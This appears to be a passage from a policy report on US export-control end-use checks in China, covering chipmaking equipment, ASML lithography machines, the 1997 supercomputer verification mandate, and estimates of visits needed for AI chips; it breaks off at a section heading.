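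In September 2008, GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had procedures for on-site reviews and an agreement allowing them. Commerce disputed the premise, saying that the 2004 understanding covered all export control inspections in China, that it already had general procedures for end-use checks, and that it had to tailor each review to the company. GAO answered that Commerce had only a draft of its procedures for choosing companies to review and would not share it, and that ordinary end-use checks were narrower than the promised reviews.

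GAO had the stronger case on this point. Commerce had called on-site reviews critical to its long-term support for the program but had not yet completed one under it. The immediate risk was small, however. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received such goods under the program, and 6 percent of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China went through it.

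The dispute ended within months with an agreement, also classified, covering on-site reviews. According to the follow-up page for GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), the two governments reached it in January 2009, and Commerce officials said the reviews had begun. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented.

### Pressure on the Chinese government

By 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security was again having trouble getting access for checks in China. It has written that its requests faced "lengthy scheduling delays". On October 7, 2022, it announced its two-step policy on governments that prevent checks.

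The first step also has a 60-day deadline, counted from the request for a check, according to *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a client alert from the law firm Akin Gump. A company could therefore be added to the Entity List a little over four months after the first request.

The policy gave Chinese companies a strong reason to press their government to cooperate. A Shanghai lawyer quoted by the South China Morning Post advised the 31 newly listed parties to contact the Ministry of Commerce immediately and arrange their checks. *U.S. adds China's YMTC and 30 other firms to 'unverified' trade list* (Freifeld and Alper, 2022) reported that the 31 included Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's top maker of memory chips. The South China Morning Post reported that they also included a subsidiary of Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking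 equipment. BIS did not disclose which of the 31 it had listed because of government obstruction.

The same rule removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List. One was a unit of WuXi Biologics, which makes vaccine ingredients. US officials had inspected its site in Wuxi that June, according to Reuters' *US puts bars on Chinese chipmaker YMTC and 30 entities* (2022). The company was still waiting for an inspection of its Shanghai subsidiary, which BIS had listed in February.

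In December 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) removed 26 more Chinese parties from the Unverified List because BIS had verified that they were genuine. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes Chinese Companies, Others From Unverified List* (2023) reported another 27 removals in August 2023, after completed checks, and its *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023) reported four more in mid-December. With the nine in October 2022, that makes 66 removals in about 14 months. BIS also kept adding companies to the list, including 13 Chinese companies only days after the last of these removals, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Unverified List* (2023).

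In December 2022, two months after putting YMTC on the Unverified List, BIS moved it to the Entity List. The South China Morning Post reported that the earlier listing had reflected concerns that YMTC could divert US technology to Huawei and to the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. In the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) stated that it was moving one Chinese party from the Unverified List to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to a blocked check, a description that fits YMTC. By contrast, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List that same week because of failed checks, according to DigiTimes.

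BIS credits the policy with getting checks scheduled in China, and the timing supports this. Chinese officials could see from the Russian cases that the threat was real. But China also lifted its strict pandemic controls that winter, and the easier travel may explain part of the change.

The removals are weaker evidence about what happens inside fabs, because an officer can confirm that a company is genuine without learning what feature sizes it produces.

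Another rule BIS issued the same day relied less on visits. According to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), the rule required a license to ship any US-controlled item to a Chinese fab if the exporter knew the item would help make certain advanced chips there. If the exporter did not know whether the fab made such chips, it still needed a license for chipmaking equipment and materials. Doubt about what a fab made was therefore enough to stop a sale unless BIS approved it, whereas under the older licenses the US government had to find out what the fab was making after the machine arrived. BIS was expected to refuse most applications, but it reviewed them case by case if the fab was owned by a company from the United States or certain allied countries.

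### Access in 2026

Some foreign-owned fabs in China did not need these licenses because they were validated end users. This status let South Korean and Taiwanese companies bring in US chipmaking equipment without applying for each shipment. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule revoking validated end-user authorizations in China. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS describes the exemption as a loophole it has closed. The fabs now need licenses, and BIS controls their capacity and technology level.

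The change gives BIS more control before shipment. It can refuse to license a machine that would let a fab expand or make more advanced chips, and it can attach conditions to each license. It is less clear whether the change improves control after shipment. Validated end users had themselves agreed to host on-site reviews and keep records for those reviews, whereas an individual license normally goes to the exporter. In both cases, US officials need China's permission to enter the fab.

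The later history of the first validated end users also shows why a buyer that passes a thorough screening may still need checking years later. BIS approved SMIC in 2007 as a reliable civilian buyer, but SMIC is now on the Entity List. Applied Materials' Chinese subsidiary was also in the first group. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a party on the Entity List. Neither fact proves that anyone misused equipment received through the program.

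China allows checks. The inspector general's June 2026 audit suggests that officers complete most of the checks that BIS approves in China and Hong Kong. It doesn't show how many checks BIS wanted to make, because specialists may not propose visits that they expect China to refuse. Its total of 642 checks also combines the mainland with Hong Kong, which has historically been much easier to inspect, and doesn't distinguish fabs from other sites.

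More recent evidence is limited. In April 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed five parties from the Unverified List, three of them Chinese, so it was probably still completing some checks in China. For fiscal 2025, the bureau reports 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and 54 were pre-license checks, but it gives no separate figure for China.

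It is therefore uncertain how readily China approves visits to fabs in late 2026. BIS can punish Chinese companies when their government blocks a check, but it can't send an officer into a mainland fab without that government's consent. The same limit applies to checks on any H200 chips that BIS licenses for sale to China.

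## Why do site visits suit lithography machines, and what do they miss?

An officer who gets into a fab can easily find a lithography machine. It is one of the largest and most expensive things in the building, and removing it takes a crew and several trucks. The maker's engineers usually installed it and often return to service it. A visit can therefore establish where the machine is, but it shows much less about what the machine is making and for whom. BIS probably does not visit lithography machines often, if at all.

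### Few, heavy and expensive

An ordinary EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. The newest type, High-NA, has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33 and costs about €350 million. Immersion DUV machines are cheaper. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, values about 90 of them at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $55 million to $80 million each.

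EUV machines weigh well over 100 tonnes and travel in pieces. *From Reaction to Strategy*, a commentary by Barath Harithas for the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares smuggling them with smuggling AI chips. One EUV machine takes up 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates. A single freight box holds 609 leading-edge AI chips, worth about $24 million at $40,000 each. A smuggler who gets that box through has 609 working products, but would need to get all 250 crates through to have a working EUV machine.

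The commentary notes far less evidence of smuggling for EUV machines than for chips. This is to be expected, but it is weak evidence that end-use checks work. The Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, so China has no EUV machines for an officer to visit. Most Chinese fabs had little reason to smuggle DUV machines because they could buy them legally.

The number of machines is also small. The table shows how many ASML sold in each of the last three full years, based on the *Strategic report* and *Financial performance* sections of its 2025 annual report and the CSIS count of EUV machines for 2023.

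| Year | EUV machines | DUV machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | 396 | 449 |
| 2024 | 44 | 374 | 418 |
| 2025 | 48 | 279 | 327 |

The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of immersion DUV shipments at 90 percent. ASML's main competitors in DUV are Nikon and Canon, both Japanese. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, so if the 90 percent figure holds for that year, its competitors shipped only about 14.

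BIS could check this many machines. It made 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds in fiscal 2025. Checking every lithography machine ASML sold in 2025 would have taken less than a fifth as many checks, even at one machine per visit, and a single visit to a large fab could cover many machines.

Growth is unlikely to change this soon. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) expects sales of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, and that its customers keep asking for more. But even if both increases went entirely into extra machines, ASML would sell only about 550 a year, starting from the number it sold in 2025.

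### Where a machine can run

A lithography machine is useless outside a fab, because it needs dozens of other machines around it and extremely stable conditions. ASML notes that when a process demands nanometer accuracy, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter a great deal. IAPS puts the cost of a new fab at $10 billion to $20 billion, of which equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent. A buyer who diverts a machine must therefore send it to another fab, and there are few to search.

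There are also few buyers. In 2025, ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38 percent of its sales, and customers in China, Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for about 80 percent.

Older machines are harder to track because many customers sell the ones they no longer need. About 95 percent of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, according to the company, including nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s. ASML refurbishes and resells some used machines itself, including 27 of the 327 it sold in 2025 (ASML (2026)), but owners can also find their own buyers. An officer who relies on the original shipping record may therefore visit a fab that sold the machine years ago.

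Reselling a lithography machine still leaves more traces than reselling a chip, because the seller has to take the machine apart and ship it, and the buyer has to find someone who can reassemble and align it. But the total stock of machines is much larger than one year's sales. ASML sold 1,194 in the three years in the table alone, so a government that wanted to track every machine would need a lasting record of owners as well as visits to new deliveries.

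### What the maker's engineers know

ASML's employees install its machines. For some customers, the company ships a machine before final testing, then completes the tests and formal acceptance at the fab. ASML therefore knows firsthand where a new machine first went into service, which BIS cannot confirm from an invoice.

ASML's contact with its customers continues for years. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's total sales. ASML attributes part of the growth in this business to certain customers using their machines more heavily, so it must have some idea of how much those customers use them. Its support engineers also use diagnostic software to plan maintenance.

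Sources disagree about how much fabs depend on these visits. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that only ASML can provide the specialized maintenance its immersion machines need. It cites one industry expert who says the machines need servicing about every six months. If the expert is right, ASML's engineers see each immersion machine in China about twice a year, far more often than any export control officer could. But ASML lists as a business risk that customers may do more of this work themselves or hire other companies. Fabs do depend on ASML, but probably less completely than the commentary suggests.

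Service records could show an export authority that a machine had moved or changed owners. Parts orders and diagnostic data might show that a fab was running a machine harder than its declared business would require. The fab's own measurement data would be even more useful. ASML sells equipment that measures the patterns on finished wafers, and software that combines those measurements with data from the lithography machine. In a fab that uses these tools, someone already has a record of the feature sizes that a visiting officer would struggle to measure.

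It is unclear whether any export authority receives such records. ASML has commercial reasons to be careful about sharing them, since customers in China accounted for 29.1 percent of its sales in 2025. A fab operator that believed the service engineers were reporting to the US government might also limit what the engineers could see, or try harder to manage without them.

This creates a trade-off for US policy. CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute want allied governments to stop ASML from servicing immersion machines in China, and the MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, would ban both selling and servicing them there. CNAS expects a cutoff to significantly degrade China's machines within a year, though that depends heavily on how much maintenance Chinese engineers can do without ASML. A cutoff would also remove the outsiders who see the machines most often. That loss may be worth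 it if the machines stop working. But if Chinese engineers keep them running, the United States and its allies will know less about machines that are still making chips.

### Which government's rules apply?

ASML is Dutch, and Nikon and Canon are Japanese, so the United States is usually not the first government to rule on a sale. ASML needs a Dutch license to export immersion DUV machines outside the European Union. In November 2025, the EU added certain Dutch controls to its own list, so the same requirement now applies to exports from every member state. ASML says this changed nothing for the company, which already needed the Dutch license. In January 2025, the Netherlands had also extended its controls to more equipment for measuring and inspecting wafers.

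These controls grew out of talks in which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed, in January 2023, to restrict lithography machines above certain performance levels. They did not publish the terms. The American Enterprise Institute criticizes the Netherlands for waiting until September 2024 to widen its first controls on immersion machines. It says Chinese firms had about two years to stockpile equipment.

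US rules can still apply to a machine that never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule can cover ASML's machines, for example, because their light sources come from Cymer, a California company that ASML owns. But when BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The American Enterprise Institute treats wider use of the rule as a last resort if diplomacy fails, because allies might see it as overreach.

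Which country's rules apply to a lithography machine can depend on who buys it, where its parts ship from, and who services it. If ASML ships an immersion machine from the Netherlands to a Chinese fab that is not on the Entity List, the Dutch government decides whether to license it, and BIS may have no US license to enforce. If ASML sends a replacement part for that machine from San Diego, the part is a US export. If an American engineer services the machine and the fab makes advanced chips, US rules limit what that engineer may do, even though the machine is Dutch. If the buyer is on the Entity List, a US license requirement may apply to items that ASML could otherwise supply.

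A Dutch or Japanese license gives that government a reason to examine the buyer and the declared use before shipment. It is much less clear what the two governments verify after delivery. In its annual report, ASML describes the license requirements it faces but doesn't mention government inspections of installed machines. Such inspections may still happen, since a company has little reason to discuss them there.

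### Is there a record of BIS visiting one?

No public record appears to show BIS visiting a lithography machine. GAO's account of the engineers' visit in February 2003 does not name the type of machine they checked, and the inspector general's 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong does not distinguish fabs from other sites.

Such visits are probably rare. BIS specialists find targets mainly in US license and shipping records. A machine that ASML sends from the Netherlands to Shanghai does not normally appear in US shipping records, and BIS has a license record only if the sale needed a US license. Without a license, an officer has no license conditions to compare with what is happening in the fab. The officer would also need permission from China, which could reasonably ask why a US official should inspect a Dutch machine.

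Some visits may still have happened. An officer checking an American etching machine in a Chinese fab could be a few rooms away from an ASML machine used on the same wafers. BIS has also licensed equipment for foreign-owned fabs in China, where its officers might have seen lithography machines.

The claim that site visits suit lithography machines is therefore an inference from the machines' physical traits and the results of checks on other chipmaking equipment. The inference is strong for location, because an officer who can find a deposition machine in a fab can also find a lithography machine. The earlier checks give much less reason for confidence about how the machines are used, since officers often lacked technical training and fabs could prepare for the visits.

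### Older machines, advanced chips

The biggest gap in site visits is that a machine can be where it should be and still be used to make advanced chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips by 2022 without any EUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute. ("7-nanometer" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not the size of any one feature.) SMIC made the chips on immersion DUV machines by splitting the finest patterns over several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning.

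A chip of this generation goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Only the dozen or so most critical layers need the extra exposures, and each may need two, three or four. The report cites estimates that SMIC's next process, at 5 nanometers, costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips may work. A commercial fab with EUV machines would not accept those costs, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have accepted them because the United States and its allies have blocked access to those machines.

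A machine used for multi-patterning need not look unusual. ASML designs its immersion machines for both single exposures and multi-patterning, so a fab can do either without modifying them. An officer standing beside the machine would see wafers going in and coming out. To tell whether they were for car chips or AI chips, the officer would need to know how many times each wafer returned for the same layer, which masks the fab used, and who had ordered the chips. That information is in the fab's records.

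Chinese buyers took 70 percent of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2024, according to CNAS. ASML needs a Dutch license for these machines, so the commentary overstates the legal position when it calls China's access to older equipment "unfettered". But CNAS reports that existing controls keep only the most advanced immersion machines out of China altogether and block less advanced ones only for particular buyers.

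### How much could the machines make?

The American Enterprise Institute estimates what the machines bought in 2024 could produce. Its calculation runs as follows:

- ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and 70 percent of that is about 90.
- Most of the 90 belong to a series that can process 275 to 330 wafers an hour.
- At 275 wafers an hour, a machine that never stopped would make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year.
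- Because of multi-patterning, a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

From this, the report concludes that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7-nanometer-class wafers. A rough check gives a somewhat lower figure. The 90 machines could make about 216 million passes a year. A wafer with 80 steps would need 92 passes if the fab doubles the exposures on 12 of those steps, or 116 if it quadruples them, so the machines could process between 1.9 million and 2.3 million wafers a year. The true ceiling could be higher, because fabs can print the simpler layers on cheaper machines and save the immersion machines for the difficult ones.

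Either way, this is a theoretical ceiling, not a forecast. It assumes that the machines run all year without stopping for maintenance and that Chinese fabs use all of them for advanced chips. In fact, many of the machines make ordinary chips, and a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can limit AI chip production even when a fab has spare lithography capacity. The estimate is therefore compatible with the much lower IAPS figure for 2026, which puts China's AI chip production at 1–2 percent of US companies' production.

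Huawei reportedly planned to ship 800,000 AI chips in 2025, mostly using silicon that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. As that stockpile ran out, Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The American Enterprise Institute judged in April 2026 that China's several hundred immersion lithography machines could almost certainly print that many.

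Huawei would need strikingly few machines to make its 1.6 million dies, which matters for end-use checks. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and only 20 percent of them work, each wafer yields 12 good dies, and Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers. At 116 passes per wafer, that is about 15.5 million passes, or the full-time output of six or seven machines. If the machines ran at half their theoretical rate, it would take about 13.

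These assumptions are crude, and other steps in production would also limit output. But even 30 machines would be a small fraction of China's total. BIS could visit a large majority of the immersion machines in China, find them all present and making ordinary chips, and still miss the ones that supply Huawei. Spreading the work over many machines would make it even harder to detect, since each would spend only a little of its time on advanced chips.

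### Affiliates and the Applied Materials case

An inspector can also confirm which company occupies a site without learning who benefits from the machine. Because the controls on less advanced immersion machines apply to particular buyers, an unlisted company can often buy what a listed one can't. According to CNAS, a listed company may also have bought such machines before the controls took effect, or may obtain them illegally from a company that the controls don't cover.

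Suppose a new fab in Shenzhen buys an immersion machine to make chips for household appliances. Huawei does not own the fab, but it chose the managers, lent the money and will buy most of the output. A visiting officer will find the right machine at the right address, with a matching serial number. To discover Huawei's role, the officer would need the loan agreements and the order book. An analyst in Washington with access to good corporate records might discover it sooner.

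BIS tried to address part of this problem with the Affiliates Rule of autumn 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The United States soon suspended the rule until November 10, 2026, as part of a trade agreement with China. ASML estimated that the rule would have affected only a limited number of its business partners. An ownership test would not catch the imaginary fab in Shenzhen, since Huawei controls it by other means.

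The $252 million penalty against Applied Materials shows that equipment has reached a listed party even when the exporter was a major American company. US law generally caps a civil penalty at twice the transaction's value or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is larger. Chipmaking machines usually cost millions, so the penalty suggests that the equipment was worth at least about $126 million.

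Applied Materials does not make lithography machines, so the case is only indirect evidence about them. But its equipment shares the traits that are supposed to make lithography machines easy to control. It is expensive, works only in a fab, and comes from a well-known maker with long-term customers. Those traits did not keep it from reaching a listed buyer. They may help investigators afterward, because large sales leave contracts, shipping papers and service records. A site visit adds less in such a case, because the officer may find the equipment exactly where the exporter sent it, and the violation is who the customer is.

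### Parts and upgrades

The parts of a lithography machine that are easiest to move are the hardest to control. ASML sells upgrade packages that bring older machines closer to the performance of newer models. These can raise the number of wafers a machine handles per hour or improve overlay, which is how accurately it lines up one layer on another. Better overlay is especially valuable for multi-patterning, where several exposures have to line up to form one pattern.

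An upgrade can change a machine's capabilities while its location and serial number stay the same, so an officer who compares the nameplate with a five-year-old invoice will find a match. To detect the upgrade, the officer would also need to record the machine's configuration, including its software, and compare it with what the maker originally delivered.

According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese chipmakers bought many of their immersion machines legally and then upgraded them to make more advanced chips. In December 2024, BIS restricted software that could reconfigure DUV machines for this purpose. The institute calls the restrictions "meaningful speed bumps" but doubts that they are enough, because China has a strong software industry and its engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools. Software is the item least suited to an end-use check, because a fab can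 receive it over a network, leaving no crate, customs form or new equipment for an officer to see.

Physical parts fall between software and whole machines. The report states that Chinese firms could buy restricted components through other countries and assemble machines at home, but that this would be much harder than buying a complete machine. That is surely right for a product with more than 100,000 parts. But a fab that already has a working machine may need only one replacement part to keep it running, and that part may fit in an ordinary box.

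End-use checks would not cover Chinese-made machines, because there would be no export to verify. In December 2025, CNAS reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from the Chinese startup Yuliangsheng, though such machines take years to become commercially viable. If SMIC brings them into production, BIS could check only the foreign parts inside them, and only if it could identify those parts.

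## What happened when Congress required a check on every exported high-performance computer?

In November 1997, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to check every powerful computer that US companies exported to a list of about 50 countries. This is the closest precedent for checking every exported AI chip. Commerce checked about a quarter of the computers exported in the first year. In the second year, exports rose by 80 percent, and Commerce made about one check for every three computers exported. The government then raised the performance threshold so far that few computers were still covered.

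### The law and its threshold

Export rules at the time rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into tiers. "Computer Tier 3" covered countries that raised military or weapons proliferation concerns, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. From 1996, US companies could sell computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in these countries without a license, but they needed one to sell to military buyers. The exporter had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military.

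Two sales suggested that export controls were not working. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, write that Russia reportedly evaded the license rules to get 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. An army-run weapons research institute in China reportedly bought a Sun Microsystems computer from a Hong Kong distributor. The Sun computer went back to the United States. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the IBM computers to a commercial computing center in the same town.

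President Clinton signed the requirement into law on November 18, 1997, as part of the annual defense bill, after two veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). *Post-shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*, in the U.S. Code, requires a post-shipment verification of "each digital computer" above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a Tier 3 country. Commerce had to send Congress a yearly list of these exports and explain in detail why it had not done any missing checks. The law set no deadline for a check and made no exception for computers that needed no license.

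Commerce at least knew what it had to find. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), exporters had to report each shipment within 30 days, giving the buyer's address and the computer's model or serial number. (The bureau took its present name, BIS, in 2002.)

The act also made exporters notify the government of each planned sale of a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and gave several agencies ten days to object. In April 1997, a senior Commerce official testified that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Once the rule took effect, the agencies reviewed 938 proposed exports in just over 13 months, or about 16 a week.

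### The first two years

GAO examined the first year's checks in a September 1999 report. Two-agent teams traveled abroad for two to three weeks, much like today's Sentinel teams, and embassy commercial officers did other checks. They had to find the computer, read its serial number, see whether anyone had upgraded it, ask who had remote access and why, and notice whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site.

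GAO does not give the time per check. In fiscal 1998, the teams made five trips to Russia, Israel, Egypt and India, where officials checked 85 computers in the law's first year. If the teams did all of these checks, a rough estimate is that each agent covered three or four computers a week. On these trips, the agents also did pre-license checks and taught companies about the export rules.

The table shows the results for computers exported between November 18, 1997, and November 17, 1998.

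| Country | Exported | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 2 |
| Twelve others | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China is the only government GAO identifies as refusing access. Until June 1998 it allowed no post-shipment verifications, citing its sovereignty, and it would not let US officials see the 105 computers that had arrived by then. It then agreed to visits under a nonbinding arrangement, but only for computers with a Chinese end-user certificate. US rules also limited the checks in China. Another 82 computers had no certificate because Commerce did not require exporters to obtain one until February 1999.

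Outside China, officials checked 103 of 199 computers, or just over half. Most of the remaining checks were planned or awaiting action at a US embassy.

In the second year, companies exported nearly 700 covered computers, 473 of them to China, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999). Officials made more than 240 checks, including 46 in China. Outside China, they made about 195 checks, while companies exported fewer than 230 computers. Some of these checks probably cleared the first year's backlog, but Commerce was close to keeping up in countries that let its officials in. In China, the number of unchecked computers rose to more than 600.

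### What the checks found

Commerce reported that all 104 checks in the first year were favorable. The total excluded another check because Commerce had not yet completed it. That check found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of US rules, and Commerce opened an investigation.

The ten-day paper review before each sale stopped far more questionable sales than agents uncovered on their visits. The agencies demanded license applications for 101 of the 938 proposed exports. Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Some of the 79 might have fallen through anyway, since buyers sometimes canceled their orders, and the agents' checks may have deterred diversion that these counts don't capture.

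William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, argued that having to check every computer made the visits less useful. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999), he complained that his staff spent too much time on banks, insurers and telephone companies. The law counted each computer separately, so buyers that ordered several times got several visits. Later that year he added that, because the United States had to ask to see every computer but could not visit them all, the host government could "pick and choose" which ones to show. The 46 checks in China found no problems, which could mean that the buyers were honest or that China had shown only harmless computers.

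Reinsch had a good argument for letting officials choose which exports to check, and GAO figures from November 1999 support it. Only about 3.4 percent of the computers approved for Tier 3 countries seemed to be going to sensitive users, judging by how many had needed a license for that reason. But the cases that had alarmed Congress involved computers sold without a license, and a program that checked only known risks could have missed them.

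Commerce also told GAO that the checks were taking staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not name any other check it had failed to do for this reason, and had no analysis of when the checks would become impossible. The evidence from the first two years supports GAO's view that Commerce had not yet reached its limit, though Commerce was right that computers would keep getting faster and cheaper.

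### How ordinary computers overtook the threshold

Congress set the threshold at 2,000 MTOPS, which was already going out of date. A study published in 1995 had predicted that computers above that level would be widely available by 1997, and the Bureau of Export Administration later confirmed that they were. According to GAO, by October 1999 a single Motorola G4 processor reached 2,469 MTOPS and an AMD Athlon 2,130. By that December, some desktop workstations costing less than $5,000 were above the threshold, so the law required an official to travel abroad to inspect each one sent to a Tier 3 country. Typical new desktops in 2004 reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

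The president could raise the performance level at which exporters had to announce their sales, after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. At first this did not affect the level for checks, which stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. In October 1999, Congress made each new level for announcements apply to checks too, and the level then rose quickly.

| Change announced | New level (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1997 level |
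|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 14 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 43 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 95 |

The White House announced the increase to 28,000 on August 3, 2000, eleven days before the previous increase took effect. In *National Emergency Caused by the Lapse of the Export Administration Act*, Clinton (2000) told Congress that the need for such large adjustments "calls into question the viability of the current approach".

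The last increase probably went too far. The Bush administration justified it by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which approach 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that were supposed to be making these servers and found that only Unisys was making them. The administration also did not base the new level on what the computers could do for a foreign military. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's own computing needs, and defense officials told GAO that the market had determined the level.

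The administration's better argument was that buyers could link many weaker computers to get the power of a strong one. GAO had itself called the controls ineffective for this reason in December 2000, though it noted that such clusters were harder to run than a ready-made machine.

### What became of the requirement

Raising the threshold reduced the number of new checks but did not cancel the old ones. Michael Garcia, Commerce's enforcement chief, explained this in January 2002 testimony to the US commission on China, published as International Information Programs' *Commerce Official Cites Need for New Export Administration Act* (2002). As Commerce read the law, it still had to check any computer that was above the threshold when exported. This accounted for much of its backlog of about 700 checks. Commerce had made 42 checks of all kinds in China in the previous 12 months. If most of the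 700 were there, clearing them at that rate would have taken well over a decade, and by then nearly all the computers would have been scrapped.

Congress never settled whether to enforce the requirement or drop it. The *Supercomputer Post-shipment Verification Act of 1999*, a House bill that did not become law, would have halted these exports to certain countries until Commerce met the act's requirements. President Clinton recommended repeal in January 2001, but the House rejected it in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

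The requirement was still in the US Code in April 2026. In 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with a measure based on calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits, and it has since raised the threshold again. Exporters must still report each covered shipment to a Tier 3 country, according to the eCFR's *High performance computers*. It is unclear whether BIS still visits each of these computers, because it does not appear to have published yearly totals after 1999.

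The United States therefore never learned how many computers it could check. It checked a few hundred a year, and when the number of required checks was about to grow much larger, it changed which computers needed checking.

### What carries over to AI chips

A law that required a check on every AI chip above a fixed performance threshold would probably have the same problem. Chips improve quickly, so the threshold would soon cover hardware that is no longer advanced, and BIS would have to keep checking that hardware or raise the threshold. This may happen more slowly than it did with computers, because a chip that costs about $40,000 is far from becoming an office product. But the law would need to specify when the duty to check an older chip ends, or BIS could still have to check chips that it no longer controls.

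Requiring the US to check every chip could even weaken its position in China, where visits still need the Chinese government's consent. Chinese officials could again allow many visits to harmless buyers and delay the few that matter.

Cost is a weaker objection to checking AI chips. Sending two agents abroad could easily cost more than a $5,000 workstation, whereas the chips in an eight-chip server are worth about $320,000. AI chips are also concentrated in data centers, where one visit can cover thousands, while the computers of the 1990s were spread among banks, railroads and telephone companies. Some of this advantage would disappear if the law required a separate check for each chip, because data centers buy in batches and officers would have to return after every delivery.

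Other differences make AI chips harder to check. Companies exported fewer than 1,100 covered computers in the first two years, far fewer than the number of AI chips sold today. An officer in 1998 was looking for a whole computer, whereas the owner of an AI server can sell the chips and keep the cabinet. A matching serial number on the cabinet therefore proves less than it did then.

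## How many visits would AI chips need?

Verifying a million AI chips could take anywhere from a hundred visits to a million, depending on how many chips an officer can check in one place. BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, on goods of every kind. That is enough capacity to visit large data centers regularly, but not to follow chips through small buyers and resellers. BIS's records also often don't show where the chips are.

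### How many AI chips are there?

Nvidia, the largest seller, publishes its revenue but not the number of AI chips it sells. There doesn't seem to be a public count of exported chips either. Many go from factories in Taiwan to their buyers without passing through the United States.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 at roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. This unit compares a chip's speed at 8-bit calculations with that of Nvidia's H100, an older relative of the H200. A B200, which is a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so if every chip in the stock were a B200, there would be about 9 million chips. The real number must be higher, because many of the chips are older and weaker.

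If companies had bought those 9 million chips evenly over five years, they would have bought 1.8 million a year. But sales have grown steeply, so the figures for 2025 and 2026 are probably much higher.

It is less certain how many of the chips are outside the United States, but even one in ten would be at least 900,000. Some planned exports are larger. In May 2025, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a deal to send more than a million advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* quotes the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, who calculated that a single planned campus in Abu Dhabi could hold up to 2.5 million B200s. One million chips is therefore a modest number for testing whether visits can keep up.

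### From designer to data center

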